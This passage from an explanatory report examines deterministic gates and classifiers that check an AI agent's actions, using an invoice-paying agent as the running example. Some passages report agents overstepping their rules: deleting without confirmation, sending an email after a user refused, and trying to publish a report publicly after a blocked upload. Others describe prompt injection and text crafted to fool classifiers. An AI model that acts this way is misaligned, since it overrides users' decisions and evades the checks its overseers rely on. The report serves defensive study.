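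The probability of a violation also says nothing about how much harm it does. Suppose the invoice agent has a one in 1,000 chance per task of overpaying a supplier by €50, and a one in a million chance of emailing the whole payroll to an outsider, which would cost the company €2 million. Multiplying probability by harm gives the expected loss:

| Violation | Probability per task | Harm | Expected loss per month |
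|---|---|---|---|
| Overpayment | 1 in 1,000 | €50 | €500 |
| Payroll disclosure | 1 in a million | €2,000,000 | €20,000 |

The overpayment is 1,000 times as frequent but contributes a fortieth as much to the expected loss. Overpayments would almost entirely determine whether the company met a single limit on the violation rate, so it should set a separate limit for each kind of harm. *CASEL* (2026) applies the same calculation within a run, multiplying each proposed tool call's estimated probability of failure by the consequence to decide how closely to examine the call before letting it proceed. Expected losses can be added across actions even when the actions are not independent.

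An average can still hide severe harm. The payroll disclosure costs nothing in 99 months out of 100 and €2 million in the other. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) therefore examines the worst outcomes separately, scoring the risk of each step in an agent's workflow and plotting the cost at each tail probability, such as the worst 1% of outcomes. The curve allows a comparison of how severe different agents' bad outcomes are, but it can only describe outcomes frequent enough to appear in the recorded runs.

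None of these methods can estimate a type of failure that is missing from everything the tester supplies. Suppose the agent discloses personal data whenever a supplier's email thread includes a sick note, which happens in one task in 10,000. If nobody has thought of this, the proposal won't favour such threads, and a forecast from 1,000 other emails won't reflect them. The company can only hope to find one by sampling real tasks, and would need about three months of the agent's work for a 95% chance of doing so.

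## What a deterministic gate can guarantee

Testing can miss a rare violation, but a gate can stop a forbidden payment before it takes effect, even if the agent proposes it for a reason nobody foresaw. The company therefore doesn't have to estimate how often the agent breaks the rule. This works only for certain kinds of rule, and only if the company builds the gate correctly.

### Inside a gate

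A gate sits between the agent's harness and its tools. When the invoice agent proposes a payment, the harness passes the proposal to the gate instead of the bank. The gate looks up the facts the rule depends on, such as the day's earlier payments, and evaluates the rule. It then either blocks the payment or sends it to the bank, and logs the decision and the outcome. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate with these steps, written in Lean 4, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs.

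Their gate also makes a reservation before it sends an allowed action. Without one, a correct rule can still allow too much when two proposals arrive close together. Suppose the cap is €10,000 a day and a supplier has already received €6,000 when two copies of the agent each propose another €3,000. If the gate compares both proposals with the same €6,000, it allows both, and the total reaches €12,000. If it reserves the first €3,000 immediately, it checks the second proposal against €9,000 and blocks it. When the bank doesn't report an outcome, the gate keeps the reservation, because the payment may have gone through.

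### What the gate depends on

NIST calls this kind of component a reference monitor in its catalogue of security controls. According to csf.tools' *AC-25*, it must be tamperproof, always in use, and small enough to analyse and test. These requirements lead to four conditions for the invoice agent.

Every consequential action has to pass through the gate. If the agent can also reach the bank through a web browser, or set up standing orders with a tool the gate doesn't cover, it can exceed the cap. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary et al., 2026) therefore inserts checks into the software wherever an agent calls a tool or sends a request, but somebody still has to find all those places.

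The agent must not be able to change the gate, its rules or its stored totals. Otherwise, an agent with command-line access might edit the file that contains the cap.

The gate must get its data from trustworthy sources. It should read earlier payments from the ledger and the date from a reliable clock, rather than rely on the agent's account of them. A claim in an email that the finance director has approved a payment doesn't count as an approval. Sankar and colleagues tie each approval to one exact action, its details and the current state of the records, and accept it only once. An approval for a €500 payment therefore can't authorise a €5,000 payment or a second €500 payment.

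Finally, the gate must block an action if an error occurs while checking it. Suppose a rule forbids payments to suppliers on a sanctions list, and the list fails to load. A poorly written program would find no match in the empty list and allow the payment. Sankar and colleagues treat missing data as an error, and their gate allows an action only if it can evaluate every relevant part of the rules without error.

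### Why the payment cap always holds

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, uses a daily cap on transfers as an example of a rule that a gate can enforce. The gate keeps a separate total for each recipient and day. With a cap of €10,000, three proposals to one supplier might go like this:

| Proposed payment | Total before | Total if allowed | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| €6,000 | €0 | €6,000 | Allow |
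| €3,000 | €6,000 | €9,000 | Allow |
| €2,500 | €9,000 | €11,500 | Block |

The total stays at €9,000 after the third proposal, so the agent can still pay the supplier up to €1,000 that day.

A short proof covers every other series of proposals. Let c be the cap, vₜ the amount of proposal number t, and Rₜ the total that the gate has reserved after dealing with it. The gate rejects negative amounts, which could otherwise lower the total and make room for more payments. The total starts at R₀ = 0, and the gate updates it as follows:

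- If Rₜ₋₁ + vₜ ≤ c, it allows the payment and sets Rₜ = Rₜ₋₁ + vₜ.
- Otherwise, it blocks the payment and sets Rₜ = Rₜ₋₁.

The reserved total starts within the cap, and each proposal either leaves it unchanged or raises it to a new total that the gate has checked against the cap. By induction, the total stays within the cap after any number of proposals. The gate reserves money before sending it, so actual payments can't exceed the reserved total. If the bank confirms that a payment failed, the gate can release that reservation, and the remaining total still covers everything that went out.

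The proof holds however the agent chooses its proposals, even if it follows an attacker's instructions or picks at random. In the earlier formula for the violation rate, p = Σₓ P(x) · v(x), the gate makes every v(x) zero, so p is zero whatever the probabilities P(x) are. The company therefore needs no sample of the agent's runs for this rule. It still has to show that the four conditions hold and that the program does what is assumed in the proof, which it can do with the ordinary tests for an automated control.

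The company also needs the gate to allow compliant payments, since a gate that blocked every payment would respect the cap too. If the day's proposed payments add up to no more than the cap, no running total can exceed it, so the gate allows them all. Researchers call a gate sound if it never lets a breach through, and transparent if it never interferes with a compliant sequence of actions. This gate is both, provided the bank reports the outcome of each payment. Without that report, the gate may have to keep a reservation for a payment that never went out, and may later block one that would have been within the cap.

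### Safety properties

The proof works because the gate can identify the exact payment that would break the cap. A rule is a safety property if every breach becomes recognisable at a definite point in the sequence of actions, after which nothing can undo it. More formally, if a sequence x₁x₂x₃… breaks the rule, there is some n for which

x₁x₂…xₙ followed by any continuation also breaks the rule

Computer scientists call x₁x₂…xₙ a bad prefix. For the payment cap, this prefix ends with the first payment that takes the total above €10,000. The company has still exceeded the limit even if it receives a refund the next day.

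In 2000, Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, proved that safety properties are the only rules that an execution monitor can enforce. An execution monitor watches a program's steps and stops the program when it is about to break a rule. It has no information about future steps or about what the program might have done instead. The proof starts from three consequences of this:

1. The monitor has to judge each sequence on its own, without comparing it with others.
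2. It can't let a breach through in the hope that a later step will repair it, because the program might stop first.
3. It has to reject a forbidden sequence after a finite number of steps.

Any rule that meets all three requirements is a safety property. In one of Schneider's examples, a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs only two states, "no file read" and "file read". It changes state at the first read and blocks any later attempt to send. The rule's author still has to identify every way the program can send a message.

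A gate still can't enforce some safety properties. Suppose the company requires a confirmation within an hour of each payment. A breach is definite once an hour passes without one, but a monitor can't keep time from passing. Schneider makes this point about a rule that limits how many seconds a user may wait for a resource. If the rule counts the program's steps instead, the monitor can prevent a breach by stopping the program. Similarly, a gate could block the agent's next payment until the agent has confirmed the last one.

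Equal treatment fails Schneider's first requirement because one supplier's 30-day wait is a breach only if a comparable supplier waits less. A gate that keeps a record across all runs can enforce a narrower rule, such as never paying an invoice while a comparable supplier's older invoice is unpaid. Someone would have to decide in advance which suppliers are comparable.

Monitors are also easy to combine. Schneider showed that several monitors together enforce all their rules, so the company can build one gate for the payment cap and another for a list of approved recipients, and test each separately.

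### Why a gate cannot guarantee the confirmation

The rule "Follow every payment with a confirmation" is not a safety property, because no finite sequence of actions definitely breaches it. However long a payment has gone unconfirmed, the agent could still send the confirmation next.

A monitor that can delay actions can guarantee more. *Edit Automata* (Walker, Bauer and Ligatti, 2003) introduced monitors that can suppress a program's actions and insert others. When the invoice agent proposes a payment, such a monitor could hold the payment and tell the agent it had gone through. The monitor would release both the payment and the confirmation once the agent proposed the confirmation, and if the agent never did, the payment would never be sent.

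*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) proved that this technique can enforce a larger class of rules, called renewal properties. An endless sequence obeys such a rule exactly when the sequence so far is compliant at infinitely many points. Renewal properties include every safety property, as well as the rule that a program must eventually carry out an audit.

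Overlapping invoices can defeat even this kind of monitor. Suppose the agent pays A, pays B, confirms A, pays C, confirms B, pays D, confirms C, and so on. It eventually confirms every payment, but at least one is always unconfirmed. A monitor that must keep the actions in order, and waits until every payment so far is confirmed, would never release anything. Ligatti and colleagues give the same example with a program that opens and closes resources. The company could avoid the problem by treating each invoice as a separate sequence.

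The false report that the payment has gone through is harder to avoid. Ligatti and colleagues warn that a monitor can't pretend to have carried out an action whose result comes from an outside system. It can't, for instance, pretend to send an email, wait for the reply, and then decide whether to send the email. Similarly, a bank may reject a payment or return a reference number that belongs in the confirmation, and the monitor can't find out the result without making the payment.

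Ray's theorem covers gates that must decide before an irreversible action. Such a gate can be both sound and transparent for a rule if and only if two things are true:

- The rule is a safety property that permits at least one sequence of actions.
- The gate's program can recognise which sequences so far are still acceptable, using the facts available to it.

If both are true, the gate follows the sequence and blocks any action that would complete a bad prefix. The rule must be a safety property because otherwise there would be a forbidden sequence whose every beginning could still continue in a permitted way. A transparent gate would have to allow every step of that sequence, and so would allow the whole sequence.

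The confirmation rule is Ray's example. If the gate allows a payment, the agent may never confirm it, but blocking the payment interferes with any agent that would have confirmed it. Ray proves that neither random decisions nor replacing one action with another solves this problem.

The company therefore has to change the arrangement. It could require the agent to notify the supplier before each payment, and a gate can check that the agent has done so. Or an ordinary program could send the confirmation when the bank reports that the payment succeeded. Sending it would then no longer depend on the agent, although the email system might still fail.

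The theorem also assumes that the facts supplied to the gate are correct. This matters most for the personal-data rule, because deciding whether an email contains personal data usually takes a fallible classifier:

| Rule | Safety property? | What a gate can do |
|---|---|---|
| Payment cap | Yes | Enforce the rule exactly |
| Personal data | Yes | Enforce the rule as accurately as it can identify personal data |
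| Confirmation | No | Require a notice before the payment |
| Equal treatment | No | Enforce a fixed order of payment among listed suppliers |

### Two languages for writing rules

Palumbo and colleagues' system, FORGE, uses Datalog, a language originally designed for querying databases. Its rules can refer to where an action's information came from. For example, the company could stop the agent from emailing outsiders anything based on a personnel file:

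- PersonnelData(e) :- PersonnelFile(e).
- PersonnelData(e) :- DependsOn(e, f), PersonnelData(f).
- Deny(a) :- Email(a), ExternalRecipient(a), PersonnelData(a).

The symbol ":-" means "if", and a comma means "and". The first line marks the contents of a personnel file as personnel data. The second marks anything that depends on marked data, through any number of steps. The third blocks an email if it is going to an outsider and carries the mark.

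To evaluate such rules, FORGE keeps a graph of messages, tool calls and results, with an arrow from each event to the later ones it may have influenced. When the agent proposes an action, FORGE waits until the graph includes everything that led to it, then combines this history with facts about the action and the identity of whoever is responsible for it. If any rule denies the action, FORGE blocks it, even if another rule allows it. If no rule applies, FORGE uses a default the company chose. Evaluating Datalog rules on a finite set of facts always finishes, so it can't leave a payment waiting forever.

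The graph includes every dependency that might exist. FORGE treats a model's message as dependent on everything in the conversation the model received. After the invoice agent reads a personnel file, the example rule would therefore block all its later emails to outsiders in that conversation, including harmless ones. The rule would also miss a home address that came from an invoice. The company would get an exact guarantee that this rule is enforced, but the rule only approximates the one it wants.

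Sankar and colleagues' LEANGUARD divides rules into permits, requirements and forbids. It allows an action only if

at least one permit holds, every requirement holds, no forbid applies, and no error occurs

Its rules can also refer to earlier events through three operators. "Previous" concerns the last relevant event, "once" means that something has happened at some point, and "since" means that a condition has held continuously from a given event onwards. The company could permit payments to approved suppliers only if the agent has looked up the purchase order and the bank details haven't changed since a clerk verified them. Each condition can be limited to one invoice or supplier, so looking up a different order doesn't count. All three operators refer only to the past, so the necessary information is available when the gate decides.

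Sankar and colleagues proved that, for every possible history, their program's decisions match a separate mathematical definition of the rules. They also built a search that looks for a permitted version of a blocked action. If an account has spent 60 units of a budget of 100 and the agent proposes to spend 70, the search can suggest 40 and prove that the rules allow it. For the blocked payment of €2,500, it could suggest €1,000 if the company accepts partial payments. The live system doesn't use this search yet, and any suggestion would still have to pass through the gate.

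### Checking the rules

A gate enforces the rules as written, including any mistakes, such as a cap on single payments where the company meant a daily total. Using a language model to translate written instructions into formal rules adds another source of error. Palumbo and colleagues offer this option but don't guarantee that the translation is correct. They do check that every relevant instruction has at least one rule and that every rule has a basis in the instructions.

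Software can find some mistakes in the rules before the gate goes into use. It can check Datalog rules for contradictions and for rules that have no effect because broader ones already cover them. It can also look for the conditions under which a sensitive action would be allowed. Palumbo and colleagues note that these analyses may be incomplete when rules refer to themselves, as the second line of the personnel-data example does. A solver can also search for a sequence of actions that the rules allow but the company would not want. It may cover only sequences up to a fixed length, as Anand and colleagues' solver does.

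A proof can cover sequences of any length. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) presents a gate for agents that type commands into a computer, and such proofs can be written about its rules. The text of a command often doesn't reveal what it will do, since a script may read any file and contact any website. The gate therefore runs each command in a temporary layer over the file system, records its requests to the operating system, and holds its network requests. It translates the recorded activity into simple actions, such as reading, copying or uploading a file, and checks them against the rules. If they pass, the gate keeps the file changes and forwards the network requests. Otherwise, it discards both.

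Tether also attaches labels to files. In one example, an agent uploads a public report to a website, which the rules allow. It then copies a confidential inventory into the report and repeats the upload command. Tether blocks the second upload because copying the inventory changed the report's label from "public" to "sensitive". The label would also follow the data through a chain of temporary files.

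To check a set of rules, the user specifies a starting state and a bad state, such as secret data entering the agent's working context. A language model tries to write a proof in Lean that no permitted sequence of actions leads from the starting state to the bad state. Like the proof for the payment cap, this proof uses induction, showing that the starting state is safe and that every permitted action preserves safety. If the claim is false, the model looks for a sequence that reaches the bad state. The model may make mistakes, but Lean checks every step and rejects an invalid proof.

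Sistla and colleagues used this method on a set of 24 rules and proved seven guarantees. For example, secret data never enters the agent's context, and the agent can't gain administrator rights after seeing sensitive or untrusted data. They also proved that, in their rule language generally, adding a permissive rule can't cancel another rule's denial, the order of the rules makes no difference, and a blocked action leaves the gate's labels unchanged. The company could therefore add a permissive rule without checking whether it overrides an existing prohibition.

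No program can determine, for every possible set of rules, whether a given rule can ever block anything. Ray proved this for a language with two counters that it can raise, lower and test for zero. Two such counters are enough to imitate any computer program, so the problem is as hard as determining whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no general method can do that.

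Ray also identified a more limited language in which a program can always find the answer. Its counters only go up, the rules compare them only with fixed numbers, and each supplier has separate counters. The language can express daily caps, quotas and bans on sending anything after a user withdraws access, but not a rule that compares one supplier's total with another's. A gate could still enforce such a rule, because it only has to evaluate the next action, and somebody might still prove a particular set of rules correct. But the company couldn't rely on an automatic check to give an answer every time.

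Proofs about rules also assume that the gate receives an accurate description of each action. Tether's guarantees depend on the operating system, the software that records each command's activity, and the translation of that activity into simple actions. Sistla and colleagues tested the translation by generating random series of file operations, carrying out each series with randomly chosen commands, and comparing Tether's decisions and labels with the known correct ones. Through these tests and another agent's attacks, they found and fixed gaps in the recording of file activity.

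## Where the guarantee of a gate stops

Rules that depend on what a text means, require something to happen later, or compare many cases suit a gate less well than the payment cap does. A gate can also enforce a rule exactly and still fail to prevent harm. Permitted steps may add up to a forbidden result, an action may have effects the gate doesn't model, or the written rule may not match the company's intent or the meaning of the law.

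### Rules that depend on meaning

A gate needs a classifier to enforce the personal-data rule, and classifiers find some kinds of personal data much more reliably than others. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) tested four common detectors on 1,773 documents. The best, Presidio, found 97% of the documents that contained a US Social Security number, and the worst found 70%. The address detectors couldn't distinguish a home address from an employer's. The invoice agent needs this distinction because its emails are allowed to contain company addresses but not an employee's home address.

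*REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on 1,000 texts in 25 languages. Presidio, which relies largely on fixed patterns, found only 7% of the most sensitive details, such as religion or date of birth. The language models GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, both since replaced by newer ones, found 74% and 77%. These are shares of individual mentions. A gate has to catch only one mention to stop an email, so it may miss a smaller share of emails than of mentions.

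Whether an action breaks a rule can also depend on who asked for it. Ray built 123 pairs of cases with identical actions and identically worded instructions. In each pair, one instruction came from the user and the other from a tool's output, which has no authority to give instructions. A classifier that sees only the action can't do better than guess, which would give the unauthorised case the higher risk score in 50% of pairs. With the context included, a small model scored the unauthorised case higher in 56% of pairs, counting ties as half, and a larger model did so in 97%.

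Anthropic had similar trouble with auto mode, a feature of its programming agent Claude Code in which a classifier approves or blocks actions in place of the user. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that in most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks the agent to tidy up a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the change history.

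### Missed violations and wrongly blocked actions

A classifier typically gives each action a risk score, and the gate blocks actions that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces missed violations but blocks more harmless actions. For any given information about an action, a classic theorem of statistics determines the minimum rate of false blocks at each rate of missed violations. Ray points out that no combination of classifiers using the same information can beat that limit.

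Anthropic's classifier works in two stages. The first makes a quick decision and leans towards blocking. The second reasons about the actions that the first flagged and releases those it considers harmless. It can therefore reduce false blocks, but it can't catch anything the first stage missed. Anthropic measured the false blocks on 10,000 real actions and the misses on 52 real cases in which the agent had exceeded its instructions. The first two columns of figures show the results. The last two apply them to a month in which the invoice agent writes 10,000 emails, of which 100 contain forbidden personal data:

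| Classifier | Violations missed | Harmless actions blocked | Forbidden emails sent | Harmless emails blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 6.6% | 8.5% | 7 | 842 |
| Both stages | 17% | 0.4% | 17 | 40 |

The rates come from programming work, so they only illustrate the trade-off for emails. The 17% is also uncertain because it is based on just 52 cases (95% interval of about 9 to 30%).

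A fallible classifier may still be better than a person who clicks through hundreds of requests. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a test in which each of 1,053 paid testers saw one dangerous command during a programming session. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic sells the product, and the testers weren't working on their own projects, where they might have been more careful.

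Some tools let a company set the trade-off itself. OpenAI (2026) offers Privacy Filter, a small model that marks personal data in text and has settings for marking more or less of it. Its documentation warns that the filter can miss initials and uncommon names, and that nobody should treat it as a compliance guarantee.

### How a small miss rate accumulates

Suppose that a share q of the agent's emails would break the personal-data rule, and that the classifier misses a share b of those. Each email then has a probability qb of being a disclosure that gets through. If the emails are independent, the probability of at least one disclosure in H emails is

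1 − (1 − qb)ᴴ

With q = 0.01 and b = 0.1, only one email in 1,000 is a missed violation, but the risk grows quickly:

| Emails | Chance of at least one disclosure | Expected disclosures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.001 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1 |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | 10 |

The classifier could miss only about one in 1,950 violations for there to be a 95% chance of a month without a disclosure. If its misses cluster, perhaps because it overlooks every address in one format, a clean month is more likely, but the expected number of disclosures is still ten.

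### Choosing a threshold by conformal calibration

Conformal calibration chooses the threshold so that the miss rate stays below a stated limit. It works with any classifier, however poor, and doesn't assume that the scores follow a particular distribution. In Ray's version, the company would take these steps:

1. Collect n emails that break the rule and have the classifier score them.
2. Choose the highest acceptable miss rate, δ.
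3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and find the one at position k, where k is (n + 1)δ rounded down.
4. Block every future email with at least that score.

With 99 examples and a limit of 5%, k is 5. A new violating email is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 5% chance of falling below the fifth-lowest score and getting through.

With too few examples, the gate can meet the limit only by blocking everything. With 18 examples and a 5% limit, (n + 1)δ is 0.95, which rounds down to zero, so there is no score to use as a threshold. The company needs at least 19 examples for a limit of 5%, 99 for 1% and 999 for 0.1%. For the 95% chance of a clean month, it would need about 1,950 examples, which would take nearly 20 months to collect if the agent writes 100 violating emails a month.

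Ray tested 23 classifiers on a set with only 35 violations, using half for calibration and half for testing. When the limit on missed violations was 5%, all 23 ended up blocking everything. A perfect classifier would have done the same, because there were too few examples. When the limit was 10%, the model Gemma 2 9B missed only 1% of violations but blocked 78% of harmless requests, so the method can limit misses without making a gate useful.

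The guarantee also requires the calibration examples and future violations to be exchangeable, meaning that swapping them would not change any probabilities. Calibration violations that staff invent may be easier to detect than real ones, and a new supplier or an updated model can change what real ones look like. People can also write text that makes a violation look harmless to a classifier. Ray found that adding such text significantly raised the miss rate of eight of 11 classifiers. Anthropic's classifier doesn't read the agent's explanations or the tools' results. This reduces the risk but also hides some useful context from the classifier.

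Even with exchangeable examples, the 5% is an average over possible calibrations. With 99 examples, about one calibration in 20 would produce a gate that misses more than 9% of violations.

A conformal guarantee may also apply to a quantity other than the miss rate. The method in *CORA* (2026), for agents that operate phone apps, limits the share of all actions that are both harmful and carried out. If 1% of the invoice agent's emails are violations, a 1% limit on that share could let the gate allow every email.

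*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) shows how such averages can hide the most dangerous errors. In its example, an agent correctly reads the invoice amount from an email, but hidden text in the email changes the account that receives the money. Fields that determine where an action goes, such as the recipient or account, made up about 12% of all fields in the paper's data. If every error fell in these fields, a 1% limit on errors across all fields would allow errors in about 8% of them.

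Each type of field is calibrated separately. Recipients and accounts had 145 to 531 examples per model, enough for a 1% limit. Passwords and other credentials had at most 22, so they had to be pooled with other high-risk fields. The invoice agent could face the same shortage, since the most harmful violations may also have the fewest examples.

### What happens when the agent tries again

After a block, an agent can usually write another draft, which gives the classifier another chance to make a mistake. Suppose that 90% of the invoice agent's drafts for a difficult email contain personal data. The classifier independently misses 10% of these and never blocks a compliant draft. On each attempt, there is a 9% chance that the agent sends a bad email (0.9 × 0.1), a 10% chance that it sends a good one, and an 81% chance that the gate blocks the draft. If the agent redrafts until something gets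 through, the chance that it sends a bad email is

0.09 / (0.09 + 0.10) = 47%

| Drafts allowed | Bad email sent | Good email sent | Nothing sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 10% | 81% |
| 3 | 22% | 25% | 53% |
| 10 | 42% | 46% | 12% |
| Unlimited | 47% | 53% | 0% |

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) derives the general formula for systems that write many answers and submit one that a checker accepts. More attempts raise the chance that the checker accepts something, but they can't raise the share of accepted answers that are correct. With an exact check, such as the one for the payment cap, the chance of a bad result stays at zero however often the agent tries.

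Retries are most harmful when the agent keeps making the same mistake. If 1% of drafts were bad, unlimited redrafting would leave the chance of sending one at about 0.1%, almost the same as for a single attempt. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found this pattern in programming tasks, where a tester accepted the first program that passed a set of tests. The share of accepted programs that were faulty rose with the number of attempts. Programs for easy tasks passed early, so later attempts were on hard tasks, where faulty programs were more likely to pass.

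The assumption that the classifier's errors are independent also matters. Suppose instead that the classifier misses every bad draft in 10% of cases and catches every one in the other 90%. Unlimited redrafting then sends a bad email only 9% of the time, because the agent eventually writes a good draft in every case where the classifier catches the bad ones. Real classifiers probably fall between these two extremes. Iyengar found that a third of wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems fooled at least six of eight model graders. Because classifiers can make the same mistakes, checking a draft with a second one may add less protection than its individual miss rate suggests.

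A company can limit retries. Auto mode returns the decision to a person after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, or ends the session if nobody is available. In the example above, a limit of three drafts would reduce the risk from 47% to 22%. Anthropic also tells the agent why the classifier blocked an action and asks it to find a safer approach, which could increase the share of good drafts. But an obstacle can lead an agent to try something worse. In an incident Anthropic describes, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The classifier blocked the second attempt.

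### Failures that appeared only with the gate

Ray measured how blocking affects complete runs. A small Qwen model carried out simulated banking, messaging, travel and office tasks in which an attacker had hidden instructions in the data. A second model scored each tool call before it took effect, and the gate dropped calls that scored at or above a threshold. Each of the three conditions had 949 runs:

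| Gate | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 | 25.4% |
| Lenient, larger classifier | 12% | 30 | 24.3% |
| Strict, smaller classifier | 78% | 4 | 18.0% |

The strict gate prevented most of the attacks, but it blocked nearly four-fifths of the agent's calls. In the 560 office tasks, no attack succeeded even without a gate, yet the strict gate blocked 85% of calls and cut the share of completed tasks from 26% to 16%. The lenient gate's effect on attacks was not statistically significant.

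Ray then reran the 389 banking, messaging and travel tasks and compared the results task by task. With the strict gate, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate, and five succeeded only with it. With the lenient gate, the numbers were 29 and 22. Ray concludes that a block can make the agent take different steps, which may end in a violation that would not otherwise have happened.

Some of these extra failures may be ordinary variation between runs. Without any gate, 45 attacks succeeded in the first experiment and 38 in the second, on the same 389 tasks. In the first experiment's travel tasks, the lenient gate blocked nothing, but successful attacks still rose from eight to nine. Running each task several times under each condition would help separate the gate's effect from chance.

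Ray's theoretical argument doesn't depend on these counts. Two agents that behave identically without a gate can react differently when a gate blocks them, with one giving up and the other proposing a new violation. The company can't distinguish them using logs from before it installed the gate, so it has to test the agent with the gate running.

A gate can also use what it has already blocked to judge the next proposal. Ray calculated the best possible gates for a simple model in which a blocked agent gets one more attempt. With the risk of a violation limited to 5%, a gate that took the first proposal into account would block 0.55 compliant proposals per run on average, compared with 1.14 for a gate with a fixed threshold. For the invoice agent, this could mean checking an email more strictly if the gate has just blocked an earlier version.

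### Later duties and comparisons between cases

A gate can't guarantee that the agent will send the supplier a confirmation after a payment, and the alternatives have drawbacks. If the agent notifies the supplier before each payment and the bank then rejects one, the supplier has been told to expect money that isn't coming. Blocking all further payments until the agent has sent the confirmation would let a fault in the email system stop the company from paying anyone.

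The company could instead run an hourly check that compares the bank's list of payments with the sent emails and alerts a clerk to any missing confirmation. This detects a breach only after it happens, which may be enough for a late confirmation but not for a disclosure of personal data.

A gate can support equal treatment by enforcing the order in which comparable suppliers are paid, but it can't make the agent pay anyone, because it can only block payments. If the agent neglects one invoice, neither its supplier nor the comparable suppliers behind it get paid on time, even though the gate has enforced the order exactly.

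The company therefore still has to compare outcomes across many cases. If the agent pays 10% of one group's invoices late and 20% of another's, the company needs about 200 invoices from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is feasible when comparing domestic suppliers with foreign ones, but a single supplier that sends one invoice a month would take nearly 17 years to send 200. The company also has to decide which differences are legitimate, such as those due to a longer payment term in a contract.

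### Permitted steps with a forbidden result

Rules can also fail when nobody is attacking the agent and every request is ordinary. *No Attack Required* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studied this with agent skills, which are packages of written instructions, often with scripts, that teach an agent to use a particular service. The researchers chose 402 skills from a public marketplace. Each had explicit safety rules and could do something consequential, such as deleting files or sending money.

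Li and colleagues translated each rule into a forbidden path, such as a user's request that leads to a deletion without confirmation. A language model then wrote realistic requests and kept rewording them, and a program searched the records of the agent's actions for forbidden paths. It found at least one violation in each of 120 skills, or 30%. This is not a violation rate, because the search was designed to find failures and some requests contained false claims of urgency or authority. They also merged the records of three runs of each request, which could create a path that no single run took. Most of the rules were instructions to the agent, not gates, but a gate that copied their wording would also contain their mistakes.

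Some violations come from combining steps that are individually safe. In the paper's example, an agent gives an outside collaborator permission to edit a document and then publishes it. Both steps may be allowed, but the collaborator can now change what the public sees. Similarly, the invoice agent might update a supplier's bank details after receiving an email and then pay an invoice to the new account. The payment is below the cap, and updating details is part of the job, but together they could send money to a fraudster.

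Once somebody has identified a dangerous combination, a gate can often block it, in this case by requiring a clerk to verify the new details first. Identifying these combinations in advance is difficult because an agent with 20 kinds of action has 400 possible sequences of two actions and 8,000 of three, most of them harmless.

### Effects that the gate does not model

A gate checks a description of an action, and the description may leave out some of the action's effects. Suppose the invoice agent emails a supplier a link to a shared folder. The gate reads the email, opens the folder, finds one invoice and allows the email. A week later, a colleague saves the payroll in the same folder. The supplier can now read the payroll, although the gate correctly applied its rule to everything that existed when the agent sent the email.

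The software may also work differently from its documentation, which Li and colleagues call a mismatch between specification and implementation. The instructions for one document-management skill required a confirmation option for publishing. When a user asked the agent to publish a document, it followed the instructions, but the publishing command didn't exist. The agent then sent a request directly to the web service, which published the document without confirmation. A gate that checked only for the documented command would have missed that request.

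A smart-home skill's rules required the agent to ask the user before unlocking a door. The skill's script asked for confirmation through a keyboard prompt, but the agent had no keyboard, and the script treated the failed prompt as consent. The skill also had a general-purpose command that could open the lock without any check. The agent used that command, so a user who asked it to unlock the front door was not asked to confirm.

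Placing the check closer to the effect avoids some of these failures. If the bank enforces the payment cap, the cap applies whether the agent uses the official payment tool, a browser or a script. The company can't enforce the personal-data rule this way, because the harm happens when somebody reads the information, and the company doesn't control the supplier's inbox.

### Rules that do not say what somebody meant

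A rule's wording may cover more than the company intended. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, which includes the name of a supplier's accounts clerk. Under that definition, the company's second rule would forbid the agent from addressing the clerk by name, even in the confirmation that the third rule requires. The company presumably meant to prohibit only disclosures made without a good reason, but it is much harder to program a check for a good reason than a check against a list of names.

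The payment cap also leaves the company to decide which time zone determines the day, whether two subsidiaries count as one supplier, and whether a refund makes room for another payment. A programmer can't code the gate without settling each question, and may choose an answer without realising that it affects compliance.

Li and colleagues found that agents also fill such gaps with convenient interpretations. The document-management skill required "explicit user confirmation in interactive mode" before deleting anything. The agent decided it wasn't in interactive mode and deleted the document without asking. Another skill told the agent to show a summary and ask for a "yes" before sending an email. The user refused to continue, but the agent sent the email anyway, reasoning that the user had already agreed by supplying the subject and text. A gate could have prevented this by accepting only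 a "yes" that came after the summary, but someone would first have had to define confirmation that way.

Careful reading often doesn't reveal these faults. When Li and colleagues asked another language model to rate how clear and specific the rules were, it rated every rule as well written in 46 of the 120 skills with violations. They recommend writing each rule as a condition that a program can check, and stating separately how it applies to a person at a keyboard, an automated script and an agent. A proof can then show that the gate follows the condition, but people still have to judge whether the condition matches what they meant. Trying ordinary requests in a sandbox gives them concrete cases to judge, and Li and colleagues' search took an average of 11 minutes per skill.

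## What tests of gates have found

Several experiments in 2026 compared agents with and without a gate on how often they broke rules and how often they completed their tasks. Most used τ²-bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which a language model plays the customer. The agent works for an airline, a retailer or a telecoms company and must follow written rules. Success depends mainly on whether the company's database is correct at the end. In some tests the gate raised task success by more than 20 percentage points, but in one it stopped most ordinary work.

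### How many rules a program can check

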